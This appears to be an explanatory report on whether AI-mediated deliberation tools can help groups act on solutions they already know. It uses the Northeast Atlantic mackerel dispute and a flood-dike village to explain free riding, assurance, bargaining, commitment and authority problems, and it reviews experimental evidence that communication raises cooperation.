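# AI-mediated deliberation and collective action failures that are not knowledge problems

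## Collective action, deliberation and the AI tools involved

A collective action failure occurs when a group misses an outcome that all its members, or nearly all, would prefer to the one they get. Some of these failures come from ignorance and end once somebody finds out what works and tells the others, but many have other causes. The owners of flats in one building may all know that the roof needs replacing, and may even have a roofer's quote, yet let it leak for years. AI-mediated deliberation is the use of artificial intelligence, now mostly programs that process and produce ordinary language, to help people exchange arguments, negotiate and find positions they can share. Researchers, governments and civic technology firms have built many such tools in the 2020s. Whether these tools can get a group to do what it already knows would help is a separate question from whether they can help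 it find out what it thinks, and probably a harder one.

### Northeast Atlantic mackerel

Northeast Atlantic mackerel is a useful test case because scientists recommend a catch limit every autumn. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland share the stock as coastal parties, and Russia also fishes it. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises on the maximum catch in tonnes for all fleets combined. The governments ask for this advice, yet they have exceeded it by an average of 39% since 2010, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025).

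The excess catch appears to come from the quotas themselves rather than from poaching. Since 2010 the governments have had no agreement on how to divide the total, so each has declared its own quota, and in every year from 2010 to 2025 those quotas added up to more than the advised catch. For 2018, ICES advised no more than 550,948 tonnes, but the quotas totalled 998,000 tonnes and the boats caught 1,023,779. From 2019 to 2024, the fleets' combined catch was slightly below their combined quotas.

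By 2025 ICES estimated the spawning stock at about 2.7 million tonnes, below the 3.07 million needed for scientists to count on normal reproduction. It cut its advised catch for 2026 by 70%, to 174,357 tonnes. Overfishing was only part of the explanation, since ICES had also revised its assessment method that year and the stock had been producing few young fish. But fishing pressure was above the sustainable level, and all the negotiating parties had the document reporting this.

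According to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025), the EU proposed a total in line with the advice at the November 2025 meeting of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, and most other members opposed the proposal. The European Commission is a party to the dispute. A month later the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands signed a deal without the EU and Greenland. In the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), the four "noted with regret" that all six could not agree on shares, and set a total of 299,010 tonnes. That figure is one of the scenarios in ICES's own table, so the four were choosing a less cautious option more than disputing the science. Under that scenario, ICES estimated a 57% chance that the stock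 would still be below the critical limit in 2027, compared with 50% if everyone followed the advice.

Their shares of that total came to 79.45%. Russia then set itself a quota of 22.5% of the same total, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026), which brings the claims to about 102% without counting the EU and Greenland. Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, expected the 2026 catch to be around 400,000 tonnes, more than twice the advised catch, in *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026).

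The countries do act, but late and by less than they know they should. The 2026 catch was roughly half that of 2025, a fair number of young fish joined the stock, and the spawning stock recovered to 3.2 million tonnes, just over the limit. ICES doubled its catch advice for 2027 as a result, though the institute reports a 33% risk that the stock will fall below the limit again in 2028 even if all the countries comply. Jonassen (2026) reported at the end of September, in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, that the countries still had no agreement on how to divide the mackerel quota. Atlantic tuna-fishing nations also failed again in November 2026 to agree on shares of yellowfin, after twelve years of catches above the limit, as Bylett (2026) reported in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*.

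None of this would change if every minister reread the scientific advice. Would it help to give the ministers, or the fishing crews and voters they represent, an AI system for talking it through?

### Payoffs, equilibria and public goods

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one participant, counting everything that participant cares about. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own, even if the result is miserable for everyone.

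A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped provide it, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for the rest. A flood wall is a typical example. Fish are instead what economists call a common-pool resource, because a mackerel that one boat catches is gone for all the others. Restraint in fishing is much closer to being a public good. A country that leaves fish in the water bears the whole loss of that catch, but shares the benefit with every other country whose boats later encounter those fish or their offspring.

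Suppose two countries, A and B, fish one stock. Cutting the catch costs a country 3, say in millions of euros of lost sales. Because the spared fish breed, each cut later brings 2 to A and 2 to B, no matter who made it. The payoffs are then:

| | B cuts its catch | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts its catch** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A does not cut** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

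If both countries cut, each gains 2 + 2 and loses 3, which leaves 1. If A cuts alone, it gains 2 and loses 3, while B gains 2. If B cuts, A gets 2 by not cutting and 1 by cutting. If B does not cut, A gets 0 by not cutting and −1 by cutting. Whatever B does, A does better by 1 if it does not cut, and the same is true of B. The only equilibrium is the bottom right corner of the table, where both get 0, although both would prefer the top left. They end up there even though both can see the whole table and neither is missing any facts.

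With slightly different numbers, the failure becomes a knowledge problem. If a cut costs only 1.5 and brings each country 2, but both countries wrongly believe it brings each of them 1, neither cuts, because 1 is less than 1.5. Once a good study shows that the true figure is 2, each country cuts at once out of self-interest, without needing a promise from the other. Research and public information can solve this kind of failure, but not the one in the first version.

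The mackerel states are a fair example of the first version. In December 2025 the EU countries agreed to the 70% cut that ICES had advised. The European fishing lobby Europêche objected angrily in *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field* (2025) that the EU was following the advice while its neighbours fished to a higher total. After talks failed to persuade the neighbours, EU ministers replaced the 70% cut with one of 48%, in line with the four-party deal, AFP reported. In the table, this is a move out of the corner where one country cuts alone.

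The table leaves out a lot. Real countries choose how much to cut as well as whether to cut, they meet again every year, and they can punish one another. A and B are also identical, so they have no reason to argue over who should give up more, whereas that argument is most of the difficulty for the mackerel states. A group may know a solution and still fail to act on it because its members want to leave the cutting to others. It may also fail because they doubt that others will join in, quarrel over shares, make promises that will not be worth keeping later, or lack the power to carry out the solution.

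### Deliberation, negotiation, mediation and voting

People who want a group to act usually tell it to talk. Deliberation is one kind of talk, the exchange of reasons. Peixoto (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, traces the idea to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wanted public decisions to rest on the better argument and not on status or pressure. A person who deliberates in this sense is open to changing their mind. If I want the closed season to start in May and show you that the fish spawn then, you may come to want that too, without my giving up anything in return.

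Negotiation is the exchange of concessions, and it does not require anyone to change their mind. In the four-party mackerel deal, for example, the parties first wrote down a share for each state and then adjusted the shares through bilateral deals. Norway's share fell from 28.24% to 26.40%, Iceland's from 12.50% to 10.50% and the Faroe Islands' from 13.35% to 12.00%, while the UK's rose from 25.36% to 30.55%. The UK gained 5.19 percentage points, the same amount the other three gave up in total.

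In practice, bargaining and appeals to reasons mix. For example, the same four states wrote that they need evidence on where the mackerel live partly to establish a basis for quota shares. But theorists dispute how far reasons can bring people with conflicting interests to agreement. Peixoto contrasts Habermas with the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who sees politics mostly as managing conflicts that argument cannot resolve. On her view, a well-run discussion among the mackerel states might help them understand why they disagree without settling the disagreement.

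A mediator is a third party who helps others reach an agreement but, unlike an arbitrator or a judge, cannot impose one. A mediator may help people deliberate, by restating one side's reasons in words the other side will listen to, or help them negotiate, by carrying offers between them. Voting counts people's preferences without requiring reasons or concessions, and the result settles the matter only among people who accept it as binding. A process can combine these methods, as in Ireland, where 99 randomly chosen citizens deliberated about the country's abortion law and the electorate then voted on whether to change it.

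### Mediators, advisers and delegates

Most of the new tools rest on a large language model, a program that engineers train on enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next, and then train further to follow instructions. Given two hundred letters about a proposed fishing closure, it can summarize them, list the points on which the writers agree, draft a compromise, or reply to each writer separately. Nobody has to write new software for the dispute, and the writers do not have to fit their views into a questionnaire. Older platforms such as Polis, an open-source program that maps where a large group's opinions cluster, work from votes on short statements, while a language model can work with the reasons people give in their own words. It can also get those reasons wrong and produce a fluent summary that does not quite match what anyone said.

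These systems take three roles. One is the mediator, which communicates with all sides to help them reach an agreement. The Habermas Machine, for example, takes a small group's written opinions, drafts a statement meant to win everyone's support, and revises it after the group criticises it.

An AI adviser talks with one person about that person's own choice. For example, a chatbot might talk privately with a skipper about what the skipper would lose, and might gain, by joining a voluntary fishing closure.

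An AI delegate makes a choice or carries out a deal on someone's behalf. For example, a fishing company might authorise a program to hand back part of the company's quota as soon as its competitors have handed back part of theirs.

One product can fill more than one of these roles, which raises the worry that a mediator could secretly act as one side's adviser. The larger difference is that delegates act, while mediators and advisers only produce words. After a mediator or adviser has finished, the skipper still has to decide whether to stay in port, but a delegate's action may be hard for its owner to reverse.

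### Why people expect these tools to help

The most obvious reason to use AI for mediation is cost. Good facilitators and mediators are scarce, and the four mackerel delegations had to meet in London in both October and November to produce an interim arrangement. A language model costs very little per conversation and can hold many at once.

An AI mediator can also talk with participants in private. A minister or a shop steward will rarely tell a full room the smallest share they would accept, because the other side would treat that figure as the starting point. Human mediators therefore meet the parties one at a time, which becomes slow when there are two hundred of them. An AI mediator could in principle talk confidentially with all two hundred on the same afternoon.

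*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to work through more than 4,000 long written answers from residents about a bitterly contested piece of land, which a city government could not have done before. Weinberg expects AI to allow structured discussion among tens of thousands of people, where the limit used to be dozens, and to provide translation and plain-language explanations for those who would otherwise drop out. Weinberg also warns that if 200 out of 10,000 comments raise the same worry about one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may fold them into a vague category or omit them.

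Peixoto recalls similar hopes for earlier technologies. A French philosopher of the revolutionary period thought the optical telegraph might make self-government possible across a whole country, and in 1919 a San Francisco newspaper expected the telephone to revive the civic life of ancient Athens. Peixoto is cautiously optimistic about AI because it might make organising easier, and so make it harder for governments to ignore people. But AI "cannot create democratic commitment where none exists", and citizens who take part in deliberation already tend to be able to speak and reach agreement without getting much response from those who govern. Weinberg is keener on the tools but also thinks the obstacles are political and bureaucratic, not technological.

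Most of these tools gather and summarise views, but the mackerel states already know one another's views well. Like many other groups, they lack an agreement on sharing the sacrifice that all of them will sign, and a reason to keep to it afterwards.

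## Five reasons groups fail to act on a solution they know

Ten households live beside a river that floods. A dike would cost 6,000 euros and save each household 1,000 in damage, or 10,000 in total. If each paid 600, each would end up 400 better off, yet nobody builds the dike.

The households may not know that a dike is worth its cost. A simple way to find out is the announcement test, in which an engineer explains the dike's cost and benefits at a public meeting and everyone believes her. If the households then build the dike, they had a knowledge problem. Perhaps they had thought it would save them only 500 each, less than their share of the cost. If there is still no dike a year later, something else is stopping them. ICES in effect runs this test on the mackerel states every autumn, and they continue to overfish.

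There is also an intentions test, which nobody could run in real life. Suppose someone published what each household truly intends to do and what would change its mind. This would solve an assurance problem, because the households are holding back only out of doubt about one another. The other four kinds of failure would mostly remain. The published intentions must include their conditions. If ten households would all gladly pay alongside the others but publish only "we are not paying", each will see nine refusals and feel confirmed in its own. They have to publish "we will pay if the other nine do".

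### Free riding

Suppose the village builds the dike in stages, and every 600 spent gives each of the ten households another 100 of protection. Ten payments of 600 complete the dike. A household that pays gets 100 back for itself and gives its nine neighbours 900 between them, so paying leaves it 500 worse off, however many of the others pay. If all ten pay, each gains 400. But if only nine pay, the tenth gets 900 of protection for nothing, so each household would rather leave the paying to the others. The announcement test changes nothing here, since every household can already work this out. In the intentions test, all ten households would post notices saying they will not pay, whatever the others do.

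In his classic book *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that a large group of self-interested people will not act on its common interest without coercion or some separate reward for those who help. He thought this was true even when there is "unanimous agreement" about the goal and the methods. He was disputing an assumption, held by many economists and political scientists, that people with a common interest would act on it much as one person acts on a personal interest.

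In Olson's argument, all the firms in an industry want a higher price, which they could get by producing less. But a firm that cuts its output alone sells less at the same low price, so none of them cuts. If they lobby the government for a price support instead, the lobby needs money, but a firm that pays nothing still gets the higher price. Olson argues that a firm in a large industry has no reason to fear that the others will stop paying if it does and the lobby will collapse, because nobody will notice one missing payment.

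As evidence, Olson notes that every major modern state has relied on taxes rather than voluntary contributions, even though patriotism is about as strong a motive as there is and law and order benefit almost everyone. This shows that goodwill is not enough, but it does not show that free riding is the reason. Citizens who would willingly pay if they were sure everyone else was paying would also need compulsory taxes to give them that assurance.

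Ten households are a small group, and Olson argued that small groups, unlike large ones, often provide some of what they need, though usually too little. The larger members also tend to contribute more than their share. If one of the ten households owned a mill by the river and got 700 of protection from every 600 spent, that household would pay for the whole dike, and the other nine would be protected for free.

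### Assurance

The households, the dike and the prices stay the same, but the contractor now builds either the whole dike or none of it, needs 600 from every household, and keeps whatever it has received if the total falls short. The table shows how much a household gains or loses under each arrangement.

| Neighbours who pay | Bit by bit: household pays | Bit by bit: household does not pay | All or nothing: household pays | All or nothing: household does not pay |
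|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −500 | 0 | −600 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 500 | −600 | 0 |
| 8 | 300 | 800 | −600 | 0 |
| 9 | 400 | 900 | 400 | 0 |

When the village builds bit by bit, not paying is better in every row, but when the project is all or nothing, paying is better in the last row and worse in all the others. The all-or-nothing case therefore has two equilibria, one in which everybody pays and one in which nobody does. If *p* is the chance that all nine neighbours pay, a household that pays expects to gain 400 × *p* − 600 × (1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.6.

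That requires a lot of trust. If each neighbour is 90% likely to pay, independently of the others, the chance that all nine pay is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so a sensible household keeps its money. Paying makes sense only if each neighbour is at least about 94.5% likely to pay. With a hundred households on the same terms, that figure rises to about 99.5%. An assurance contract removes the risk of paying by requiring the contractor to return the money if the total falls short.

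The economist Amartya Sen named this problem in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), which is about how much a society should save for the future. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, sets out the two games in that article. In the "isolation paradox", not cooperating is the better choice whatever the others do, as when the village builds bit by bit. In the "assurance problem", cooperating is the best choice if and only if all the others cooperate. Hammond adds that anyone who cares about the general welfare should want to turn the isolation game into the assurance game. The village does this just by switching contractors, but the switch also gives every household the power to stop the dike.

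David Hume noticed in 1739–40 that the same task can create both assurance and free-rider problems. In his example, which Cullity recounts in *The Free Rider Problem*, two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part. A thousand people cannot, because they have trouble planning the work together, and each looks for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest. The two neighbours face an assurance problem at worst, while the thousand also face a free-rider problem.

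If real groups resemble the two neighbours more often than Olson thought, they need less policing, because people facing an assurance problem have their own reason to set up a rule and keep to it. *Institutions and the Free Rider* makes roughly this point, and criticises the standard free-rider game for not explaining how institutions begin.

The 39% is also why the engineer had to speak at a public meeting. Suppose she had written to each household instead, and all ten had read the letter. They would all know the dike works, but each would think there was one chance in ten that any given neighbour had thrown the letter away unread, and a neighbour who hadn't read it wouldn't pay. Everyone would keep their money again. At a meeting, people hear the engineer and also see one another hearing her. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone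 knows it, and so on.

The announcement test can make an assurance problem look like a knowledge problem, because the public meeting gets the dike built even in a village where every household already knew the solution. Asking each household privately beforehand whether it thinks the dike is worth the money would avoid this confusion.

### Bargaining

Now suppose that five of the ten households live on low ground and five up the slope. The dike is worth 1,600 to each lowland household and 400 to each upland one, which still makes 10,000 in all. Equal shares of 600 would leave each upland household 200 worse off than with no dike, so they refuse. But if each upland household pays *u* and each lowland household pays 1,200 − *u*, the dike is fully funded, and nobody is worse off for any *u* from 0 to 400.

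The arithmetic doesn't determine which *u* they should choose. An upland household can argue that every household should gain the same amount, which makes *u* zero and each household's gain 400. A lowland household can argue that households should pay in proportion to what they get, so that upland households pay 240 and lowland ones 960. Both principles are respectable, and each side gains 240 more per household under its own principle than under the other's.

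Alesina and Drazen's *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1989; journal version 1991) uses a quarrel over who pays to explain why governments let ruinous deficits and inflation continue for years after everyone agrees they must end. After the First World War, politicians in France, Germany and Italy agreed that their countries had to reduce large deficits, but the right wanted taxes at the same rate for everyone, or taxes on goods, while the left wanted levies on wealth and higher rates for the rich. France finally stabilised its finances in 1926 under Raymond Poincaré, with a programme quite similar to his programme of 1924.

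Israel is an even better case because a knowledge problem gave way to another kind of failure. In the early 1980s, people genuinely disagreed about whether the government's budget was causing the country's high inflation. Even after most people accepted that ending the inflation would take harsh measures, labour refused the job and wage losses involved. The programme that worked, in July 1985, contained many measures the government had earlier rejected.

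Alesina and Drazen call this a war of attrition, after a model from biology in which two animals fight until one gives up. Two groups each wait for the other to give in, and both lose by waiting. The first to give in pays more than half of the new taxes. At each moment, a group compares what it would lose by waiting a little longer with the chance that its rival gives in during that time, multiplied by what it would gain if the rival did. It gives in when the two are equal. The delay is longer when the groups expect a more unequal split of the taxes.

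Suppose each year without the dike costs a village household a tenth of what the dike is worth to it, or 160 for a lowland household and 40 for an upland one. The quarrel is over 240. An upland household could wait six years before the delay cost it more than it stood to win, but a lowland household could wait only a year and a half. If both sides knew this, the lowland households would have little reason to hold out. The delay comes from each side's uncertainty about how much waiting costs the other, and Alesina and Drazen state that their model needs that uncertainty.

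The intentions test therefore fits this case least well. Publishing what each side intends to pay, zero in one case and at most 960 in the other, does not settle the dispute. Publishing each side's breaking point could settle it, but only because one side would then give in, whereas an assurance problem can be solved without anyone giving up anything. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its breaking point, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem sets a limit on how well any mediator can overcome that incentive.

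In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) later found in a large sample of countries that stabilisations were more likely in a crisis, at the start of a new government's term, and under strong governments with a large majority. The first result fits the war of attrition well, because a crisis makes waiting harder to bear. The finding about strong governments suggests that many of these quarrels end because one side becomes able to impose its terms, without the sides reaching agreement.

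### Commitment

Perhaps the lowland households accept that they should bear most of the cost but can each raise only 600 in cash this year. Each upland household would then have to pay 600 too, which is 200 more than the dike is worth to it. To make up for this, the lowland households promise to repair the upland road next year. The repair would cost each lowland household 200 and be worth 300 to each upland household. If they keep the promise, every upland household gains 100 and every lowland household gains 800.

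Next year, however, the dike will be standing, and a lowland household that skips the road repair will save 200. The upland households foresee this and refuse to pay, so the dike is not built. The lowland households lose 800 each because they cannot bind themselves to repair the road. Publishing their intentions does not help, even if they sincerely mean to do the repair, because they will still gain by skipping it once the dike is up. A contract that a court would enforce does help. A strong enough sense of shame would also help, by changing the payoffs.

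The best-known account of commitment problems comes from the study of war. War harms both sides, so there should always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight anyway. One of his explanations is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep to any such settlement.

His example is two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeating the game does not help, because the one who trusts first may be killed before the next round.

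The same reasoning applies to two states that dispute territory worth 100, when each would lose 10 by fighting and whoever attacks first wins seven times out of ten. Attacking first is worth 70 − 10, or 60, so each state needs more than 60 to prefer peace, and they cannot both have that much. Both would prefer an even split, which gives each 50, to a war in which both attacked at once, which gives each 40. But the split does not hold, because each could expect 60 by attacking first, even though neither misjudges the other or hides anything. Fearon doubts that many wars start quite this way. He thinks it more likely that an advantage to striking first narrows the range of workable deals until some other quarrel becomes dangerous.

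The economist Daron Acemoglu made a similar argument about domestic politics in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). Applied to politics, the Coase theorem predicts that if there are no bargaining costs, people will agree on efficient policies whoever holds power. Acemoglu replies that those in power cannot bind themselves, because they control the state that would enforce the bargain. A ruling class might accept a reform in return for compensation, but once the reform has removed it from power, nobody has to pay.

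*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, tested this idea by varying how far the players could commit themselves. More ways to commit led to better outcomes for the group, even when using them meant that power changed hands. Laboratory conditions are very different from those of a revolution, but it is useful to see the effect when the experimenters control the rules and ideology plays no part.

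### Lack of authority

Finally, suppose all ten households have paid and the contractor is ready to start, but the district office refuses the permit. The households do not need to persuade one another, and publishing their intentions would only show that they all agree.

Formal models tend to remove this kind of failure by counting the office as an eleventh player. Sometimes that is right. If the office refuses because the dike would push water onto the next village, the original group was too small, and the larger group has a bargaining problem. But the official may gain nothing by approving a dike and expect the blame if it breaks. Another meeting among the ten households would then waste their time, because the official can stop them and has no stake in the result.

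Authority is also the oldest remedy for the other kinds of failure. In Cullity's account, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that everyone is better off under a ruler strong enough to punish those who break the peace. A mayor who could tax the village would end the free riding and could settle who pays what. But people who would all be better off with some ruler may still disagree about which one, which is itself a bargaining problem.

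### Climate agreements, silent majorities and a developer who waits

Climate policy is the example most people would give of free riding, since a country that cuts its emissions is in much the same position as one that leaves fish in the sea. Cullity accepts this description for nations, considered as bodies that last for centuries, but not for the people alive at any one time. Most of the harm from what rich older people burn today will fall on younger and future people, and the older generation is not worse off for having burned it. So there is no outcome that everyone alive today and everyone in the future would prefer, and on this view the problem is not a collective action failure but something "worse than that".

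Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, question whether free riding accurately describes even nations. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews, and found the evidence for free riding weak given the theory's influence. They think climate politics is mostly a conflict over who wins and who loses. In the dike village, this would be a quarrel between households on the slope and households on the low ground, rather than ten households each waiting for the other nine. Penalties for countries that shirk would do little to help a government that cannot get a carbon tax past its own coal regions, but compensating those regions might.

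Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, a reply to that article, say its argument depends on two supposed implications of free riding, that countries should match one another's policies and that they should do nothing without a formal agreement that limits free riding. The claim about matching is open to doubt. In the table above, a household that builds bit by bit loses 500 if it pays, whatever its neighbours do, so it has no reason to match them. Matching makes sense in assurance problems, or in free-rider problems among countries that meet every year and can retaliate. The EU did behave this way on mackerel, giving up its 70% cut after its neighbours had set a higher total. So free riding may well describe the fishery better than it describes the climate.

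Groups can also fail to act because of what social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which most members privately hold a view but each wrongly believes that the others do not. Suppose the only place for the dike is the village green. Every household would happily give up a strip of the green, but each thinks the others would be outraged, so nobody proposes it. An engineer's announcement that the dike works would change nothing, because everyone already knows that. Holding a secret ballot and announcing the result would quickly remove the obstacle.

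That makes it a form of assurance problem in which households contribute opinions instead of money. Each household would speak up if it were sure that enough others agreed. This is about the easiest form to solve, because after a secret ballot no household has to trust another. In the all-or-nothing dike, by contrast, a household that has read nine sincere pledges could still lose 600 if one neighbour loses his job.

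The developer who waits is harder to classify. Suppose a company that builds advanced AI systems says it would slow down for safety if its rivals did. If it means this, it faces an assurance problem. But a company that would most like to race ahead while its rivals slow down has just as much reason to say the same thing, because it also wants them to slow down. The two companies differ in what they would do once all the others had slowed down (the last row of the table), and nobody can tell that from a press release.

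Even if every company in a group is sincere, the group could run into a commitment problem later if the leading company came close to something very valuable. The stakes are even higher between governments. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It argues that commitment problems in particular add to the risk that a rival will attack a state before it succeeds. Fearon's work on preventive war partly supports this. A state that is about to become much stronger would like to promise not to exploit its strength, but it cannot make the promise believable.

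### Whether most failures are missing information after all

A critic could object to the scheme by arguing that most groups that seem to know the solution but fail to act still lack knowledge about one another. People in an assurance problem don't know what others will do, people in a state of pluralistic ignorance don't know what others think, and the groups in Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition don't know how much the others are suffering.

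Scholarly usage gives the objection some support. Cullity reserves "collective action problem" for cases in which people's interests conflict, and calls a failure that comes only from missing information a coordination problem. Cullity (2025), in *Notes to The Free Rider Problem*, explicitly counts quarrels over shares, where everyone wants some agreement but each side prefers a different one, as collective action problems. Much of what this report calls an assurance problem would fall outside his definition.

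Still, the objection does not apply to the district office, the unrepaired road, or free riding, where a household keeps its money even when it knows everything about its neighbours. It is strongest for bargaining, where the missing information is about the people themselves. They often have a good reason to lie about it, whereas an engineer has no reason to lie about a dike.

Another of Fearon's examples is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, so they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew better how good its army had become, and most historians think its government would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese announcements about the quality of Japanese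 troops, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. So Japan kept to itself the information that could have prevented the war.

A group in this position cannot follow the advice to "tell each other the truth" until it has some way to make the truth safe to tell or hard to fake. More research into the solution will not provide that.

There is also reason to doubt that hidden information explains as much as the critic thinks. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that explanations based on hidden information often account poorly for long conflicts and give an odd reading of the history in some cases. This seems right, since two armies that have fought for five years have learned a good deal about each other's strength and should have settled if ignorance were the only obstacle. A similar doubt applies to the mackerel states, which have had sixteen years of meetings,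 published quotas and published catches to learn how stubborn the others are.

Most real failures have more than one of these causes, and fixing one often reveals another. In the village, the road repair offered a way to settle the quarrel over shares, but it depended on a promise that nobody could rely on.

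## Why talk should change nothing in theory, and what it changes in experiments

Most people would tell the ten households to sit down together and talk about the dike. Many game theorists would expect nothing to come of it if free riding is the obstacle. They call talk that costs nothing and binds nobody cheap talk, and the case against it is short:

1. In a free-rider problem, each person does better by not contributing, whatever the others do.
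2. Cheap talk can change what people believe about one another, but it leaves the payoffs as they were.
3. People choose whatever pays them best, given what they believe.
4. So cheap talk cannot get anyone to contribute.

The conclusion does follow. If premise 1 is true, no belief about the neighbours would make a household want to pay, so what they say doesn't matter. Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are "but words".

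Meeting repeatedly does not help much in theory either. If everyone knows that the village will collect money exactly twenty times, nobody has a reason to pay the twentieth time, because goodwill is useless after that. Paying the nineteenth time then cannot encourage anyone to pay the twentieth, so nobody has a reason to do that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If nobody knows how many rounds there will be, game theorists can hardly make a prediction, because the possible equilibria range from total failure to the best outcome available, as Ostrom (2009) notes in *Analyzing Collective Action*.

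Which premise fails depends on what counts as a payoff. If only money counts, premise 3 is false, since many people will give up money to keep their word or to avoid cheating neighbours who have already paid. If everything a person cares about counts, premise 3 is true almost by definition, but premises 1 and 2 are false for many people. A household that would be ashamed to shelter behind a dike its neighbours paid for is not always better off refusing to pay. A household that promises to pay changes its own payoffs, because if it refused it would now have to live with breaking its word. The sceptic is still right about anyone who cares only about the money, and most groups probably contain a few such people.

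### The commons game

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent years testing the sceptic's argument that talk should change nothing in the laboratory. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could talk, groups that could fine one another, and groups that could do both.

In the experiment Ostrom (2005) describes, eight people sit at separate terminals, and in every round each receives 10 tokens to divide between two markets. A token in the safe market pays 5 cents. The shared market pays the group 23X − 0.25X² cents, where X is the total number of tokens the group puts into it, and each person's share is proportional to the tokens they put in. The shared market works like a fishery, where the first boats do well and each extra boat lowers everyone's catch.

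The group does best with 36 tokens in the shared market, which earns each player about 91 cents a round. But if one player adds a token, that player gains about 7.6 cents and the other seven lose about 7.9 cents in total. In equilibrium everyone puts in 8 tokens, 64 in all, and earns 66 cents. The temptation to take more than one's share is much the same as in a free-rider problem, though strictly this isn't one, because a player's best choice depends on what the others take.

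The experimenters measured success as a share of the most a group could gain over using only the safe market. Equilibrium play gets about 40% of that. After ten silent rounds, some groups learned they could talk before each later round. They left their terminals, sat in a circle, agreed on a plan, then went back and chose in private. Afterwards they saw the group's total but not what each person had put in. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports the results below.

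| What players could do | Tokens each | Share of possible gain | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but choose | 10 | 37% | |
| Talk before every round | 10 | nearly 100% | 5% |
| Nothing but choose | 25 | −3% | |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fine one another, no talk | 25 | 39%, all of the improvement lost to fines and fees | |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fines and fees | |
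| Agree on a plan and their own fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Turn down the chance to do so | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Without talk, the groups with 10 tokens did about as badly as the theory predicts. Individual players rarely settled on the predicted 8 tokens, though. Many put more into the shared market when it had paid more than 5 cents a token in the previous round and less when it hadn't, so total investment kept rising and crashing.

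When players could talk, they kept their agreements on all but 19 of 368 occasions. If somebody cheated, the others could not tell who, so they complained to the whole group. A remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the cheat comply again. According to the sceptic's argument, neither the agreement nor the insult should have had any effect.

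The last two rows are weaker evidence than they look. Six groups had the chance to write their own rules. Four did, and the two that declined may have been less cooperative to begin with. The 62% figure is also uncertain, because Ostrom's 2005 book repeats it in the text but also prints a later summary of the same experiments that gives 73%.

The poor result for fines without talk seems to hold up. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that fines did not raise cooperation in a similar game, with or without talk, while informal agreements worked much better. Ostrom worked on another experiment, in which players gathered tokens on a screen. A university news release summed it up in its title, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

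### Two reviews of the experiments

Many other researchers have let people talk before playing a social dilemma, a game in which private and group interests conflict. In *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Sally (1995) analysed 35 years of experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a game like the one the two fishing countries play. Sally concluded that pure self-interest usually failed to explain the results, and that it predicted the wrong direction for the effect of money stakes.

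*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 comparisons of people who could communicate with people who could not. Communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations, an uncommonly large effect for social psychology. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not.

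The effect size was 1.21 for face-to-face talk and 0.46 for written messages. The average participant who talked face to face cooperated more than about 89% of silent participants, and the average participant who exchanged written messages cooperated more than about 68% of them. Balliet found no significant difference between talking once before a repeated game and talking throughout it.

### What talk does to people

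Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five explanations for these effects, which can all be true at once. Talk may help people understand the game, make promises, judge one another's character, feel like a group, or set up norms.

Better understanding is the least relevant explanation here, because it means talk solved a knowledge problem. It may account for part of the success in the commons game, where players had to work out that 36 tokens was the best total. It can't account for much in a simple prisoner's dilemma, where anyone can see from the payoff table that both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

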